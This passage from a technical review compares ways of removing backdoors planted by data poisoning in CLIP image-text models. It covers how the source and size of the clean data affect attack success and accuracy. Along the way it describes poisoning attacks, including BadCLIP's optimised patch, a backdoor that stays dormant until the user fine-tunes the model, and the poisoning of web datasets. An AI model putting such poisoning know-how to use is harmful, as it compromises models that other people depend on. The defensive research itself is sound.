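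| Pretraining pairs | Poisoned pairs | Poisoning rate | ASR before cleaning | ASR after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 75 | 0.0025% | 95.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 million | 300 | 0.01% | 98.1 | 3.7 |
| 3 million | 1,500 | 0.05% | 99.9 | 7.7 |
| 1.5 million | 1,500 | 0.1% | 98.9 | 10.9 |
| 500,000 | 1,500 | 0.3% | 99.7 | 24.7 |

All five backdoors had almost the same ASR before cleaning, but their ASRs after cleaning differed by a factor of ten. Even someone who knows the trigger and can measure the initial ASR can therefore hardly tell from it how difficult a backdoor will be to remove.

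The table also suggests that a clean set's share of the pretraining data, which is how its size is often stated, is a poor guide to whether the set is adequate. The clean set is 20% of the pretraining data in the bottom row and 3.3% in the top row, yet the bottom row has by far the worst result.

Two things weaken the trend somewhat. For the runs with less pretraining data, Bansal and colleagues give the weight on the self-matching loss as 8 in one place and 1 in another, and they report that a weight of 8 lowers the bottom row to 14%. The models in the last two rows were also trained on less data overall, so they differ from the others in more than their poisoning rate.

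Singh and colleagues avoided that last problem by keeping the fine-tuning set at 400,000 pairs and changing only the number of poisoned pairs. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the striped patch had an ASR of 62% after CleanCLIP and 42% after PAR. At 0.25%, the ASRs were 40% and 19%. Halving the poisoning rate lowered the ASR after PAR by about 23 points, more than the 14-point drop when the clean set grew from 100,000 to 250,000 pairs.

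An attacker who plants poison in web data probably reaches a rate far below 0.5%, so the sweep on the re-poisoned OpenAI model may overstate how many clean pairs it takes to remove such a backdoor. The one test of PAR on a model poisoned from scratch is consistent with this. Singh and colleagues trained that model on 1 million CC3M pairs with 0.05% poison and a noise overlay, and cleaning with PAR's standard settings cut the ASR from 91.3% to 0.0%. But the overlay is an easy trigger, and the clean set was a quarter the size of the pretraining set. The model also classified only 5.9% of ImageNet images correctly before cleaning and 6.1% after, so the test is weak evidence about models that people would want to use.

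#### What 100,000 pairs cost in accuracy

In the cleaning runs by Verma and colleagues, all with CleanCLIP and 100,000 pairs, the drop in accuracy varied widely. Besides the results given earlier, the table includes a second trigger, a vision transformer and a checkpoint poisoned with both losses. Each figure is the relative change in accuracy for the most accurate model with an ASR of 5% or less.

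| Poisoned model | Pretraining or poisoning with contrastive loss only | With contrastive and self-matching loss |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 from scratch, 3 million pairs, noise patch | +3% | −17% |
| ResNet-50 from scratch, 6 million pairs, noise patch | +1% | −45% |
| Model from scratch, label-consistent patch | +10% | −16% |
| Vision transformer from scratch, 6 million pairs, noise patch | −30% | −41% |
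| Public OpenAI checkpoint, poisoned by fine-tuning, noise patch | −17% | −33% |

With the same method and number of clean pairs, the change in accuracy ranges from a 10% gain to a 45% loss. The two models in the second row started with nearly the same accuracy and ASR, so an ordinary evaluation would not have distinguished them.

Verma and colleagues recommend pretraining with the contrastive loss alone, so that the model can still be cleaned later. That advice did not work well for the vision transformer in the fourth row, which was pretrained this way and still lost 30% of its accuracy. The vision transformer pretrained with both losses lost more, but few users would accept either result. Most current CLIP models use vision transformers, so this row is more relevant to them than the favourable results on ResNet-50 models.

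All these figures are also close to a best case. Verma and colleagues picked each model from runs at many learning rates, after measuring the ASR with the real trigger at every epoch. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't choose this way, and would often end up with a model that is less accurate, still backdoored, or both.

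## Experiments that change the source of the clean pairs

Nearly all the cleaning runs described so far used clean pairs from CC3M, the dataset that also carried the poison. A user with a suspect checkpoint is unlikely to have such a close match, but might have their own captioned photographs, a public dataset that somebody has checked, or pictures from an image generator. In tests of a few such substitutes, the backdoor usually weakened about as much as it does with CC3M pairs, and sometimes more, but the model lost more accuracy. Some of these runs also changed the training settings, so it is hard to tell how much of that loss comes from the data.

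### What clean data can match

Clean pairs can resemble the data that carried the poison or the model's pretraining data. For a small model trained from scratch on poisoned CC3M, these are the same. For an OpenAI model that researchers re-poisoned with CC3M pairs, they are very different, because nearly all of the model's training came from 400 million other web pairs. Clean CC3M pairs closely resemble the data that poisoned this model but only loosely resemble its pretraining data.

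| Set-up | Pretraining data | Data that carried the poison | Clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models trained from scratch | CC3M | CC3M | CC3M, COCO or SBU Captions |
| Re-poisoned OpenAI models | 400 million web pairs | CC3M | CC3M or generated pairs |
| A large model poisoned during pretraining | Hundreds of millions of web pairs | The same web pairs | Whatever the user has |

The two kinds of match probably help in different ways. Pairs that resemble the pretraining data reinforce what the model already does well, which should protect its accuracy. Pairs that resemble the poisoned data might make it easier to undo what the poisoning changed, though none of the experiments below isolates that effect.

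It may also matter whether the model has already trained on the clean pairs. Bansal and colleagues describe their clean set as 3.3% of the pretraining data, so their small models had apparently seen those pairs many times before cleaning began. Singh and colleagues kept their clean set separate from the pairs they used for poisoning.

### Cleaning with COCO and SBU captions

Bansal and colleagues ran CleanCLIP on their four poisoned CC3M models with 100,000 pairs from either COCO or SBU Captions. COCO consists of photographs of everyday scenes, with captions that paid annotators wrote to describe them. SBU Captions contains about a million photographs from Flickr, with captions by the people who uploaded them. The table compares these runs with the earlier ones on 100,000 CC3M pairs. Each cell gives the ASR and then the clean accuracy, in per cent.

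| Trigger | Before cleaning | CC3M | COCO | SBU Captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (noise patch) | 99.9 / 19.1 | 10.5 / 18.1 | 29.3 / 15.0 | 2.5 / 15.1 |
| Blended (noise overlay) | 99.5 / 18.3 | 7.2 / 18.1 | 0.0 / 14.9 | 19.7 / 15.0 |
| WaNet (warping) | 99.2 / 18.8 | 0.1 / 18.7 | 3.8 / 15.4 | 5.4 / 15.3 |
| Label-consistent (noise patch) | 83.6 / 19.3 | 11.1 / 19.0 | 6.0 / 15.0 | 0.0 / 15.1 |
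| Average | 95.5 / 18.9 | 7.2 / 18.5 | 9.8 / 15.1 | 6.9 / 15.1 |

On average, the two substitutes, COCO and SBU, removed the backdoors about as well as CC3M did, but the results varied widely by trigger. COCO left 29.3% of the BadNet backdoor and removed Blended completely, while SBU left almost none of BadNet and 19.7% of Blended. COCO did much better against the label-consistent attack, which also uses a patch. With one run per cell and no consistent pattern, these figures don't support a ranking of the two datasets.

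Accuracy fell by nearly 4 points, a fifth of these weak models' accuracy before cleaning. Bansal and colleagues call the decline minor and attribute it to the difference between CC3M and the new datasets. That explanation is plausible, but they also changed the training settings. The default cleaning run uses a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight of 1 on the self-matching loss. For COCO and SBU, they report their best results, which came from a learning rate of 0.0005 and a weight of 8. That learning rate is fifty times the default and the same one they used to train the models from scratch.

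The higher weight is unlikely to have reduced accuracy much, since raising it to 8 made little difference in their runs on CC3M. The learning rate is a much more likely cause. In the tuning runs by Singh and colleagues, tripling it removed most of a striped-patch backdoor from an OpenAI model and lowered accuracy by nearly 6 points. A fiftyfold increase could easily explain both the removal of the backdoors and the lost accuracy, whatever the source of the pairs.

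The accuracy figures support the same conclusion. All eight runs ended between 14.9% and 15.4%, although COCO's careful descriptions and Flickr users' own captions are quite different kinds of text. If the mismatch with CC3M had caused the loss, accuracy would probably have differed more between the two sources. A setting shared by all eight runs is the simpler explanation, although the two datasets could also happen to be equally unsuitable.

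The paper lacks a control run on CC3M pairs with the same high learning rate and weight. An accuracy near 15% would point to the settings as the cause, and one near 18% would point to the data. The length of the runs is also uncertain, because the paper gives ten epochs in one place and five in another.

Judging by the choice of settings, the new data may have been harder to use. Bansal and colleagues presumably tried the default learning rate on COCO and SBU first, and they would have had little reason to raise it fiftyfold if the default had worked. If so, pairs from another source can remove a backdoor, but they need more aggressive training, which lowers the model's accuracy.

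Two further details make it harder to generalize from the COCO result to other clean sets. COCO has about five captions for each photograph, and Bansal and colleagues do not state whether their 100,000 pairs use each photograph only once. Banana, the target label in these attacks, is also one of COCO's 80 labelled object types, so the clean set contained many correctly captioned examples of it. A user's own archive might contain no examples of the attacker's target, a case these runs did not test.

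### An attack that resists even well-matched data

The BadCLIP attack is a harder test of any clean set. *BadCLIP* (2024), which introduced it, presents it as able to bypass both detection and fine-tuning defences. The attacker optimises the patch so that the model places triggered images close to real pictures of the target. In *Neural Antidote*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) plotted the image vectors of a model with this backdoor. The triggered images lay inside the region that the model assigns to the target class, but still some distance from the genuine examples.

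This design may make the source of the clean pairs less important. Clean fine-tuning strengthens the match between images of real bananas and the word "banana". If the patch works partly through the same image features as real bananas, correctly captioned banana images from any dataset could help preserve the backdoor.

The published results for CleanCLIP against BadCLIP differ widely even on the same type of model, a re-poisoned ResNet-50. Kong and colleagues measured an ASR of 94.4% and an accuracy of 57.7% after cleaning. Singh and colleagues measured an ASR of 89.6% and an accuracy of 54.0% with the settings that BadCLIP's designers chose for CleanCLIP, and 40.1% and 53.8% with their own settings.

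Training settings alone therefore changed the ASR by about 50 points at nearly the same accuracy. With differences that large between papers, only a very large effect of the data source would be noticeable. These comparisons don't vary the source, so they don't show whether COCO, SBU or generated pairs would do better or worse against BadCLIP.

The backdoor also persisted in a larger model, ViT-L/14. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* reports that CleanCLIP with 100,000 CC3M pairs reduced BadCLIP's ASR on this model from 100.0% to 73.6%. The contrastive loss alone reduced it only to 93.3%.

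### What cleaning on CC3M makes a model forget

For a re-poisoned OpenAI model, CC3M closely matches the poisoned data, but its images cover far fewer subjects than the 400 million web pairs used to train the original model. Its captions also replace proper names with general words, such as "actor" for an actor's name, so training on CC3M gives the model no examples of the names it learned from raw web captions.

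*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* measured some of this forgetting in OpenAI's ViT-B/32 model, which was poisoned with 500,000 CC3M pairs and then cleaned with 100,000 separate CC3M pairs. The paper tested zero-shot classification on ImageNet, SUN397 (photographs of 397 kinds of place) and CIFAR-100 (tiny images of 100 kinds of object).

The table gives the results for the BadNet patch as percentages. RoCLIP is a method for training CLIP models on poisoned data. It periodically matches each image with the most similar caption in a pool instead of its own caption.

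| Model | ASR | ImageNet | SUN397 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original public model | 0.0 | 63.3 | 63.2 | 65.6 |
| After poisoning | 84.5 | 61.7 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| Cleaned with contrastive loss only | 13.7 | 51.4 | 56.5 | 52.4 |
| Cleaned with CleanCLIP | 4.1 | 51.4 | 56.5 | 48.4 |
| Cleaned with RoCLIP | 47.9 | 50.0 | 58.5 | 40.8 |

CleanCLIP lowered the poisoned model's accuracy by a relative 11% on SUN397, 17% on ImageNet and 24% on CIFAR-100. ImageNet accuracy, the usual measure, therefore understated the loss on CIFAR-100 and overstated it on SUN397. Results were similar for the Blended and WaNet triggers, where accuracy after CleanCLIP was 55.7% and 56.4% on SUN397, and 52.3% and 53.4% on CIFAR-100.

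Accuracy fell most on CIFAR-100, whose images are 32 pixels wide and look little like the photographs in CC3M. It fell least on SUN397, which contains ordinary photographs of places. This fits the idea that a model forgets most on images unlike those in the clean set, but two test sets are too few to establish it.

CleanCLIP's self-matching loss did not cause most of the damage. Using the contrastive loss alone gave the same accuracy on ImageNet and SUN397 and only 4 points more on CIFAR-100. Training on CC3M doesn't by itself damage a model either. The attackers also fine-tuned on CC3M, for ten epochs over 500,000 pairs, and accuracy fell by less than 2 points on each of the three tasks.

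The attackers used a learning rate of 0.000001, and the cleaning runs used 0.00001. The learning rate times the number of updates, a crude limit on how far a weight can move, is about 0.04 for the poisoning and 0.16 for the cleaning. The harm seems to require both a narrow dataset and a large movement of the weights. Cleaning has to move the weights a long way to remove the backdoor, so it exposes a weakness in the clean set that would not show if the weights moved less.

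Cleaning with pairs as varied as the pretraining data might avoid the forgetting. None of these experiments cleans an OpenAI model with such a mix, so how much accuracy it would save is unknown. The same paper's own method, which subtracts the weight changes linked to a known trigger, avoided most of the loss, with 61.5% accuracy on SUN397 and 63.9% on CIFAR-100.

#### Whether the model had seen the clean pairs before

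The contrastive-only row above differs sharply from the ablation by Bansal and colleagues, in which that loss alone left the BadNet ASR at 99.8%. The new experiment used the same loss, number of CC3M pairs, learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, but the ASR fell to 13.7%. On the larger ViT-L/14, the ASR was still 58.0%.

The models differ in type and in how they were poisoned, and either difference could explain the gap. Another possible cause is that the small models had already trained on their clean pairs for 64 epochs, whereas the re-poisoned OpenAI models received clean pairs that the attacker's fine-tuning had not used. Training a model again on pairs it already fits well changes its weights little, so the backdoor survives. This last explanation is speculative for CLIP, but the classifier experiments described below support it.

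### Generated pairs

Singh and colleagues also tested whether synthetic pairs could replace real ones entirely. They note that 250,000 real clean pairs are expensive, because someone must either find and remove the poisoned examples in a web dataset or write the captions. They instead used SynthCLIP, a dataset of synthetic pairs originally made for training CLIP models from scratch.

In SynthCLIP, a language model writes each caption, and a text-to-image diffusion model generates an image from it. The diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by the caption. Web captions often describe their images badly or mention things the images don't show. SynthCLIP's captions usually match their images, apart from the generator's mistakes, because each image is made from its caption.

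SynthCLIP pairs resemble neither the CC3M pairs that carried the poison nor the photographs in OpenAI's pretraining data, so they should work badly if cleaning needs a close match to either. Singh and colleagues cleaned re-poisoned ViT-B/32 models using PAR with its usual threshold and training settings. The table gives results in per cent for the striped patch and the text watermark. The last two columns show results from the same top-five caption test on COCO photographs as before, first without the trigger and then with it.

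| Trigger | Clean pairs | ImageNet accuracy | ASR | Retrieval | Retrieval ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped patch | None (poisoned model) | 59.8 | 99.1 | 72.5 | 98.9 |
| | 250,000 from CC3M | 54.4 | 50.1 | 69.5 | 53.5 |
| | 250,000 generated | 50.0 | 15.9 | 71.0 | 22.6 |
| | 500,000 generated | 48.0 | 3.7 | 69.4 | 8.8 |
| Text watermark | None (poisoned model) | 59.3 | 99.8 | 71.8 | 99.8 |
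| | 250,000 from CC3M | 56.1 | 37.3 | 70.2 | 45.4 |
| | 250,000 generated | 49.5 | 5.9 | 70.2 | 15.1 |
| | 500,000 generated | 49.3 | 5.2 | 70.2 | 11.0 |

The generated pairs removed far more of both backdoors than the same number of real ones, but they also lowered ImageNet accuracy by 4 to 7 points more. Retrieval on COCO didn't get worse, and for the striped patch it was slightly better with 250,000 generated pairs than with real ones.

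Singh and colleagues attribute the lower ImageNet accuracy to the large shift from real to generated images and to their learning-rate schedule. They suggest that SynthCLIP's better captions explain the good retrieval scores. That is plausible, because COCO's captions also carefully describe what an image shows.

Doubling the generated set from 250,000 to 500,000 pairs lowered the ASR of the striped patch by 12 points but hardly changed that of the watermark. As in the sweeps over clean-set size, the larger set also meant more updates, which may explain the drop.

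#### Comparing at similar accuracy

PAR trades accuracy for backdoor removal, so a fair comparison of real and generated pairs needs runs with about the same accuracy. Singh and colleagues ran part of this comparison for another purpose when they raised PAR's distance threshold on the same ViT-B/32 model with 250,000 CC3M pairs.

| Clean pairs | Threshold | ImageNet accuracy | ASR | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
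| CC3M | 2.15 | 54.4 | 50.1 | 69.5 |
| CC3M | 2.25 | 53.4 | 44.2 | 68.6 |
| CC3M | 2.3 | 52.3 | 40.6 | 65.0 |
| Generated | 2.15 | 50.0 | 15.9 | 71.0 |

With real pairs, the ASR fell by 9.5 points as accuracy fell by about 2 points. If that trend continued, the ASR would be roughly 30% at 50.0% accuracy, about twice the ASR with generated pairs. This extrapolation is rough, and the ASR was already falling more slowly at the last step. Still, the generated run's lower accuracy seems to explain only part of its advantage on this model.

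The advantage of generated pairs is clearer in retrieval. Real pairs at the highest threshold lowered the retrieval score to 65.0%, and the ASR was still 40.6%. Generated pairs kept the score at 71.0%. For a user who mostly searches images by description, generated pairs were better on both retrieval and ASR.

The results for generated pairs are less favourable on ResNet-50. Singh and colleagues varied the threshold for both generated and CC3M pairs, using the striped patch as the trigger. The two curves of ASR against accuracy were similar, but the generated pairs gave slightly lower accuracy. Both kinds could remove the backdoor completely if the user accepted a large enough loss of accuracy. The results on the two models suggest that generated pairs are roughly as good as CC3M pairs at a given accuracy. Their large advantage on ViT-B/32 may not carry over to other models.

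The fixed threshold also complicates the comparison, because PAR uses the clean pairs to measure how far the model has moved. A distance of 2.15 on generated images isn't necessarily the same distance on real photographs. The contrastive loss then restores the match between generated images and their captions, and accuracy on real photographs recovers only as far as that improvement carries over to them. This would explain why ImageNet accuracy fell further while the backdoor weakened more.

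Singh and colleagues report results for generated pairs only with PAR and only on these two triggers. These results may not apply to CleanCLIP, because its self-matching loss depends on image distortions that may affect generated pictures differently from real ones.

#### Whether the generator can be trusted

A user who cleans a model with generated pairs has to trust the generator instead of a dataset. Text-to-image models also learn from unchecked web images and captions. Stable Diffusion, for example, was trained on images from LAION, a family of web datasets that developers also use to train CLIP models. Singh and colleagues note that researchers have gained control of part of LAION-400M at low cost. Early versions of Stable Diffusion also used the text encoder of an OpenAI CLIP model to encode prompts.

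How much this matters depends on how the backdoor got into the checkpoint. If someone poisoned a public model and re-uploaded it, they had no influence over a generator the user chose independently. The generated images would then almost certainly lack the attacker's trigger, so the user could treat them as clean for this purpose.

If the attacker poisoned web data, the checkpoint and the generator may both have been trained on the same doctored images. If enough of those images paired a striped patch with a caption about bananas, the generator might sometimes draw the patch when a prompt mentions bananas. The clean set would then contain correctly captioned images of bananas with the trigger, much like a label-consistent attack, and fine-tuning on it could reinforce the backdoor.

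The risk probably depends on the trigger. Generators can reproduce stock-photo watermarks, so they could plausibly reproduce a text watermark like the one Singh and colleagues tested. A small patch of random noise is harder for a diffusion model to reproduce exactly, and the poisoned images would be a tiny share of its training data.

If developers disclose what their generators were trained on, it is sensible to choose one whose training data differs from the suspect model's. Real web datasets such as CC3M and SBU Captions need the same care because they also come from websites that other people control.

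### Evidence from image classifiers

Ordinary image classifiers take much less compute to train than CLIP models, so researchers can change the source of the clean data while keeping everything else fixed. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, did this with seven attacks and seven cleaning methods. They poisoned 10% of the training images and gave every method a clean set 5% the size of the original training data. They ran each experiment five times, which the CLIP studies rarely do.

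Their clean sets came from five sources:

- **Seen images**, taken from the model's own training data, with perfect knowledge of which ones were poisoned.
- **Reserved images**, which came from the same dataset but which the model had never seen.
- **Brightness-shifted images**, which imitate photographs taken in different lighting.
- **Synthetic images** from generative models.
- **External images**, which for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, came from ImageNet and were shrunk to the same size.

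Seen images preserved accuracy best with every cleaning method, but they sometimes left the backdoor in place. For example, ordinary fine-tuning on seen images did poorly against the Blended trigger, and unseen images removed more of the backdoor. Wei and colleagues suggest that unseen images push the weights further from those of the poisoned model. That supports the idea that the contrastive-only run by Bansal and colleagues failed partly because the small CLIP models had already been trained on their clean pairs.

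The next table gives accuracy and then ASR, in per cent, for the BadNet patch on CIFAR-10. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. ANP and NPD change much less. ANP prunes the neurons that seem to carry the backdoor, and NPD inserts a small layer to filter the backdoor's effect.

| Clean images | Fine-tuning | ANP | NPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 88.7 / 1.9 | 89.0 / 1.3 | 87.9 / 0.2 |
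| Brightness-shifted | 88.2 / 1.6 | 86.9 / 0.3 | 87.6 / 0.4 |
| Synthetic | 86.2 / 3.2 | 88.4 / 0.5 | 87.3 / 1.0 |
| External | 76.4 / 1.7 | 82.7 / 0.0 | 84.3 / 0.1 |

Every combination removed this backdoor almost completely, so the source of the clean images affected only accuracy. Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning was 12 points lower with external images than with reserved ones, even though Wei and colleagues had chosen the external images to represent the same ten classes. The gap was about 6 points for ANP and less than 4 for NPD.

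Synthetic images did little harm on CIFAR-10 but a great deal on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. On Tiny ImageNet, models treated with FT-SAM, a stronger variant of fine-tuning, ended with 15.4% to 22.0% accuracy, depending on the attack. Generated images may work reasonably well in place of real ones for a simple task, but much less well when the model has to tell many similar classes apart.

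#### Adapting the images to the model

Wei and colleagues also propose a repair for mismatched data, which they call Guided Input Calibration. Before cleaning, it adds a small change to each clean image so that the poisoned model becomes more confident in the correct label. Writing $f$ for the model, $x_i$ for an image with label $y_i$, $g(x_i)$ for its altered version and $\ell$ for the classification loss, the method solves

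$$\min_{g}\sum_i \ell\big(f(g(x_i)),y_i\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|g(x_i)-x_i\|_\infty\le 0.1$$

The altered images produce features closer to those of the original training data. Altering external images raised the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 from 76.4% to 85.1%. On Tiny ImageNet, altering synthetic images raised the accuracy of FT-SAM to between 39.6% and 45.0%.

The theoretical argument for the method covers a classifier with two classes. Let $\phi$ be the model's feature vector for an image, with length at most $M$, and let $W$ be the weights of the final layer. The model's confidence $p$ depends only on the score $s=W^\top\phi=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose an altered image and a training image $x'$ have the same confidence and hence the same score. The sum of their feature vectors must then have length at least $2|s|/\|W\|$, and the parallelogram law gives

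$$\|\phi(g(x))-\phi(x')\|^2\le 4M^2-\frac{4s^2}{\|W\|^2}$$

As confidence rises, $s$ grows and the two images' features must lie closer together, but the bound only becomes useful at high confidence. At a confidence of 0.5, $s$ is zero and the bound is $4M^2$, which holds for any two feature vectors of this length.

The bound also allows the training image $x'$ to be poisoned. Some of the model's most confident training examples for the attacker's target class contain the trigger, and the theorem doesn't prevent the method from moving clean images of that class towards them. Wei and colleagues limit the size of the change for this reason, and report that the altered images don't resemble poisoned ones. In their tests against the BadNet patch, the ASR never rose by more than about one point.

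#### What carries over to CLIP

In both settings, clean data from another source can remove a backdoor at least as well as matched data, but the model usually loses some accuracy. The classifier study makes the CLIP results more believable because it changed the data and kept the training settings fixed, while the COCO and SBU runs changed both.

The sizes of the effects don't carry over to CLIP. The BadNet patch was easy to remove from these classifiers, while patches are the hardest common triggers to remove from CLIP. A clean set of 5% also isn't feasible for a large CLIP model, since 5% of 400 million pairs is 20 million. A classifier has fixed labels, so Wei and colleagues could only vary the images. Clean pairs for CLIP can also differ from the original data in their captions, and the retrieval results with SynthCLIP suggest that caption quality matters.

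Guided Input Calibration relies on class labels, so it would need changes to work on CLIP. A natural version would adjust each image until the poisoned model matched it more closely to its caption. That would carry the same risk when a caption names the attacker's target, and the user wouldn't know which captions do.

The most useful finding for a CLIP user is probably that methods that change less of the model lost less accuracy on mismatched data. CleanCLIP and PAR fine-tune both encoders in full, much like the ordinary fine-tuning that lost 12 points on external images. A user whose only clean pairs come from an unrelated source should therefore expect to lose more accuracy than in the published CC3M results, and should measure the loss on the tasks the model will perform.

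## Experiments that use data from the user's own task

Many people download a CLIP model for a single job, such as sorting product photographs or recognising plant diseases, and already have labelled images for it. Each image has a class name instead of a caption, and there may be only a few dozen images per class. The user can fine-tune the whole image encoder on these images, train a small classifier on top of the encoder, turn the labels into captions, or add a few trainable vectors to an otherwise fixed model. These options differ in how much of the model they change and in whether the result is useful for other jobs.

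### Fine-tuning the whole image encoder

Bansal and colleagues trained the image encoders of the four poisoned CC3M models from their CleanCLIP experiments as ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The loss was cross-entropy, which falls as the model gives the correct label a higher probability. They trained for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times CleanCLIP's default. The table gives averages over the four triggers, in per cent.

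| Labelled images | Images per class | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (poisoned model, zero-shot) | 0 | 18.9 | 95.5 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 12.7 | 0.0 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 21.9 | 0.0 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 41.0 | 0.0 |

The highest ASR in any of the twelve runs was 0.17%. The amount of poison made no difference either. The model pretrained on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, had an ASR of 24.7% after CleanCLIP and 0.03% after fine-tuning on 50,000 labelled images.

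Fine-tuning on 5,000 labelled images, five per class, removed the backdoor as well as fine-tuning on 50,000 did, and better than CleanCLIP did with 100,000 caption pairs. But the 5,000-image run left the model less accurate than before fine-tuning. Bansal and colleagues suspect catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites most of what a network learned earlier. If so, the backdoor disappeared along with much of the encoder's useful knowledge, and only the 50,000-image run had enough data to build a good classifier in its place.

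The fine-tuned model can predict only the classes in its training labels. It no longer compares images with text, so a user can't add a class by writing a new caption. Bansal and colleagues measured its ASR only on ImageNet, the task they had trained it for, and did not test whether the encoder was clean for other tasks. One measurement suggests that the encoder was still somewhat sensitive to the trigger. The squared distance between the vectors of an image with and without a Blended trigger fell from 1.62 to 0.71 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.57 after CleanCLIP and 0.4 in a model that had never been poisoned.

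The near-zero ASRs also come from weak models and simple triggers. *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) reports fine-tuning a re-poisoned OpenAI ViT-B/32 on ImageNet labels, apparently against the BadCLIP attack, which left an ASR of 10.1% and an accuracy of 60.7%. That ASR is far below the 92.5% left by contrastive fine-tuning on CC3M, but the attack still succeeded about one time in ten.

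*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor that lies dormant in the released encoder and becomes active when the user fine-tunes the whole model on clean task data, with an ASR of up to 97%. The attacker has to guess the kind of task in advance and have some similar data, which is easier for common tasks than for unusual ones.

### Training only a classifier on a frozen encoder

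A cheaper and very common approach leaves the encoder as it is and trains a linear classifier on its output. The classifier has a weight vector $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each class $c$, and assigns image $i$ to the class with the highest score

$$s_c(i) = w_c^\top u_i + b_c$$

Bansal and colleagues trained a classifier with clean ImageNet images on an encoder that had learned the BadNet backdoor. The classifier had an attack success rate (ASR) of 89.8%. When they cleaned the encoder with CleanCLIP before training the same kind of classifier, the ASR was 3.7%. Accuracy was about 40% in both cases, so a user could not tell from accuracy which encoder had the backdoor.

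Clean labels do not help here because training changes only $w_c$ and $b_c$. The encoder is frozen, so a triggered image keeps the vector $u_i$ it had after poisoning. Poisoning moved the vectors of triggered images towards those of banana captions, and pretraining did the same for real pictures of bananas. A weight vector that scores real bananas highly therefore tends to score triggered images highly too.

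The two groups are still far apart. Bansal and colleagues measured an average squared distance of 1.5 between them with the Blended trigger, or a cosine similarity of 0.25. A classifier could use that difference to separate them, but it has no triggered images to learn it from.

*BadEncoder* (2021) had already shown on OpenAI's CLIP that classifiers other people train on an image encoder's output inherit a backdoor planted directly in the encoder. It reports that these classifiers have a high attack success rate and normal accuracy.

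#### When a low ASR is misleading

Zhang and colleagues' results look quite different. On their re-poisoned ViT-B/32, a linear classifier had an ASR of 3.1% for BadNet, 5.5% for Blended and 0.7% for WaNet, but 99.7% for BadCLIP. The difference from Bansal's results may come from how the models learned the trigger. Bansal's small model learned it over 64 epochs of pretraining, while Zhang's learned it in a few epochs of gentle fine-tuning, which perhaps moved triggered images towards the banana caption without making them resemble photographs of bananas. BadCLIP's attacker optimises the patch to create that resemblance, so a classifier trained on real photographs labels the triggered images as bananas.

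The low figures don't mean that the trigger had stopped working, though. Zhang and colleagues also measured how many triggered images each model classified correctly. A clean CLIP model managed 58.3% with the BadNet patch and 54.2% with the Blended overlay. The linear classifier managed 28.0% and 14.9%. The trigger still ruined most answers, but sent them to other wrong classes instead of to the attacker's target. ASR misses this kind of damage entirely. (Their BadCLIP figures for this classifier don't fit together. A model that labels 99.7% of triggered images "banana" cannot classify 5.6% of them correctly, so the two numbers must come from different runs.)

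The size of the encoder matters as well. On ViT-L/14, the linear classifier's ASR for the BadNet patch was 23.5%.

### Turning labels into captions

A user who wants to keep both encoders can use a template to turn each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a banana", and run a caption-based method on the image-caption pairs. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) did this with 20,000 ImageNet images, 20 per class, on re-poisoned ViT-B/32 models. The table compares the ASR after cleaning with 500,000 CC3M pairs (first figure) and with these 20,000 images (second figure).

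| Trigger | Contrastive loss only | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow patch (BadNets) | 44.1 / 99.7 | 31.5 / 99.8 | 41.2 / 98.0 |
| Noise overlay (Blended) | 75.7 / 90.1 | 0.1 / 33.4 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Wave pattern (SIG) | 22.8 / 93.2 | 8.0 / 91.0 | 43.2 / 80.1 |
| White patch (BadEncoder) | 0.1 / 5.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 0.1 / 25.7 |
| Optimised patch (BadCLIP) | 89.6 / 99.9 | 77.5 / 99.9 | 19.6 / 99.9 |
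| Optimised overlay (BadVision) | 38.1 / 82.9 | 18.4 / 80.8 | 11.8 / 77.7 |

With the labelled images, all three methods left the attack success rate above 77% for four of the six triggers. Wang and colleagues conclude that these methods depend on large clean datasets.

The comparison is less clear than it seems because it changes the number of pairs, their source and the length of training together. At ten epochs and batches of 64, the larger set gives about 78,000 updates and the smaller one about 3,100. At the learning rate Wang and colleagues used for CleanCLIP, a weight can move by at most roughly 0.35 with the larger set and 0.014 with the smaller one. A tenfold higher learning rate on the same images might have removed much more of the backdoor, with some loss of accuracy. Still, the published settings are unlikely to work for a user with 20,000 labelled images.

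GARD, Wang and colleagues' method, worked much better with the same images and number of updates. For every image, it searches for a faint overlay and a small patch that move the image's vector as far as possible, then trains the encoder to give the altered image the image's original vector. A contrastive loss on the template captions protects accuracy. The ASR fell below 1% for all six triggers, and accuracy was between 57.6% and 61.7%, at most about 2.5 points lower than before.

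GARD needs the full 20,000 images for some triggers. With one image per class, the ASR was 14.6% for BadCLIP and 87.6% for BadVision. With ten images per class, it fell to 2.1% and 15.9%, and with twenty, to 0.8% and 0.6%. The runs also differ in length, so the differences in ASR may come from the number of updates rather than the number of images. The set doesn't have to include the target class. With no images of BadCLIP's target class, the ASR was 0.03%.

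### Tuning prompts inside the image encoder

Prompt tuning freezes the model and trains a few extra input vectors, called prompts. In a vision transformer, each layer receives a list of vectors, one per image tile plus a summary vector that eventually becomes the image's vector. Zhang and colleagues' repulsive visual prompt tuning (RVPT) adds 50 trainable vectors to that list in each of the later layers. These vectors amount to 0.27% of the model's parameters.

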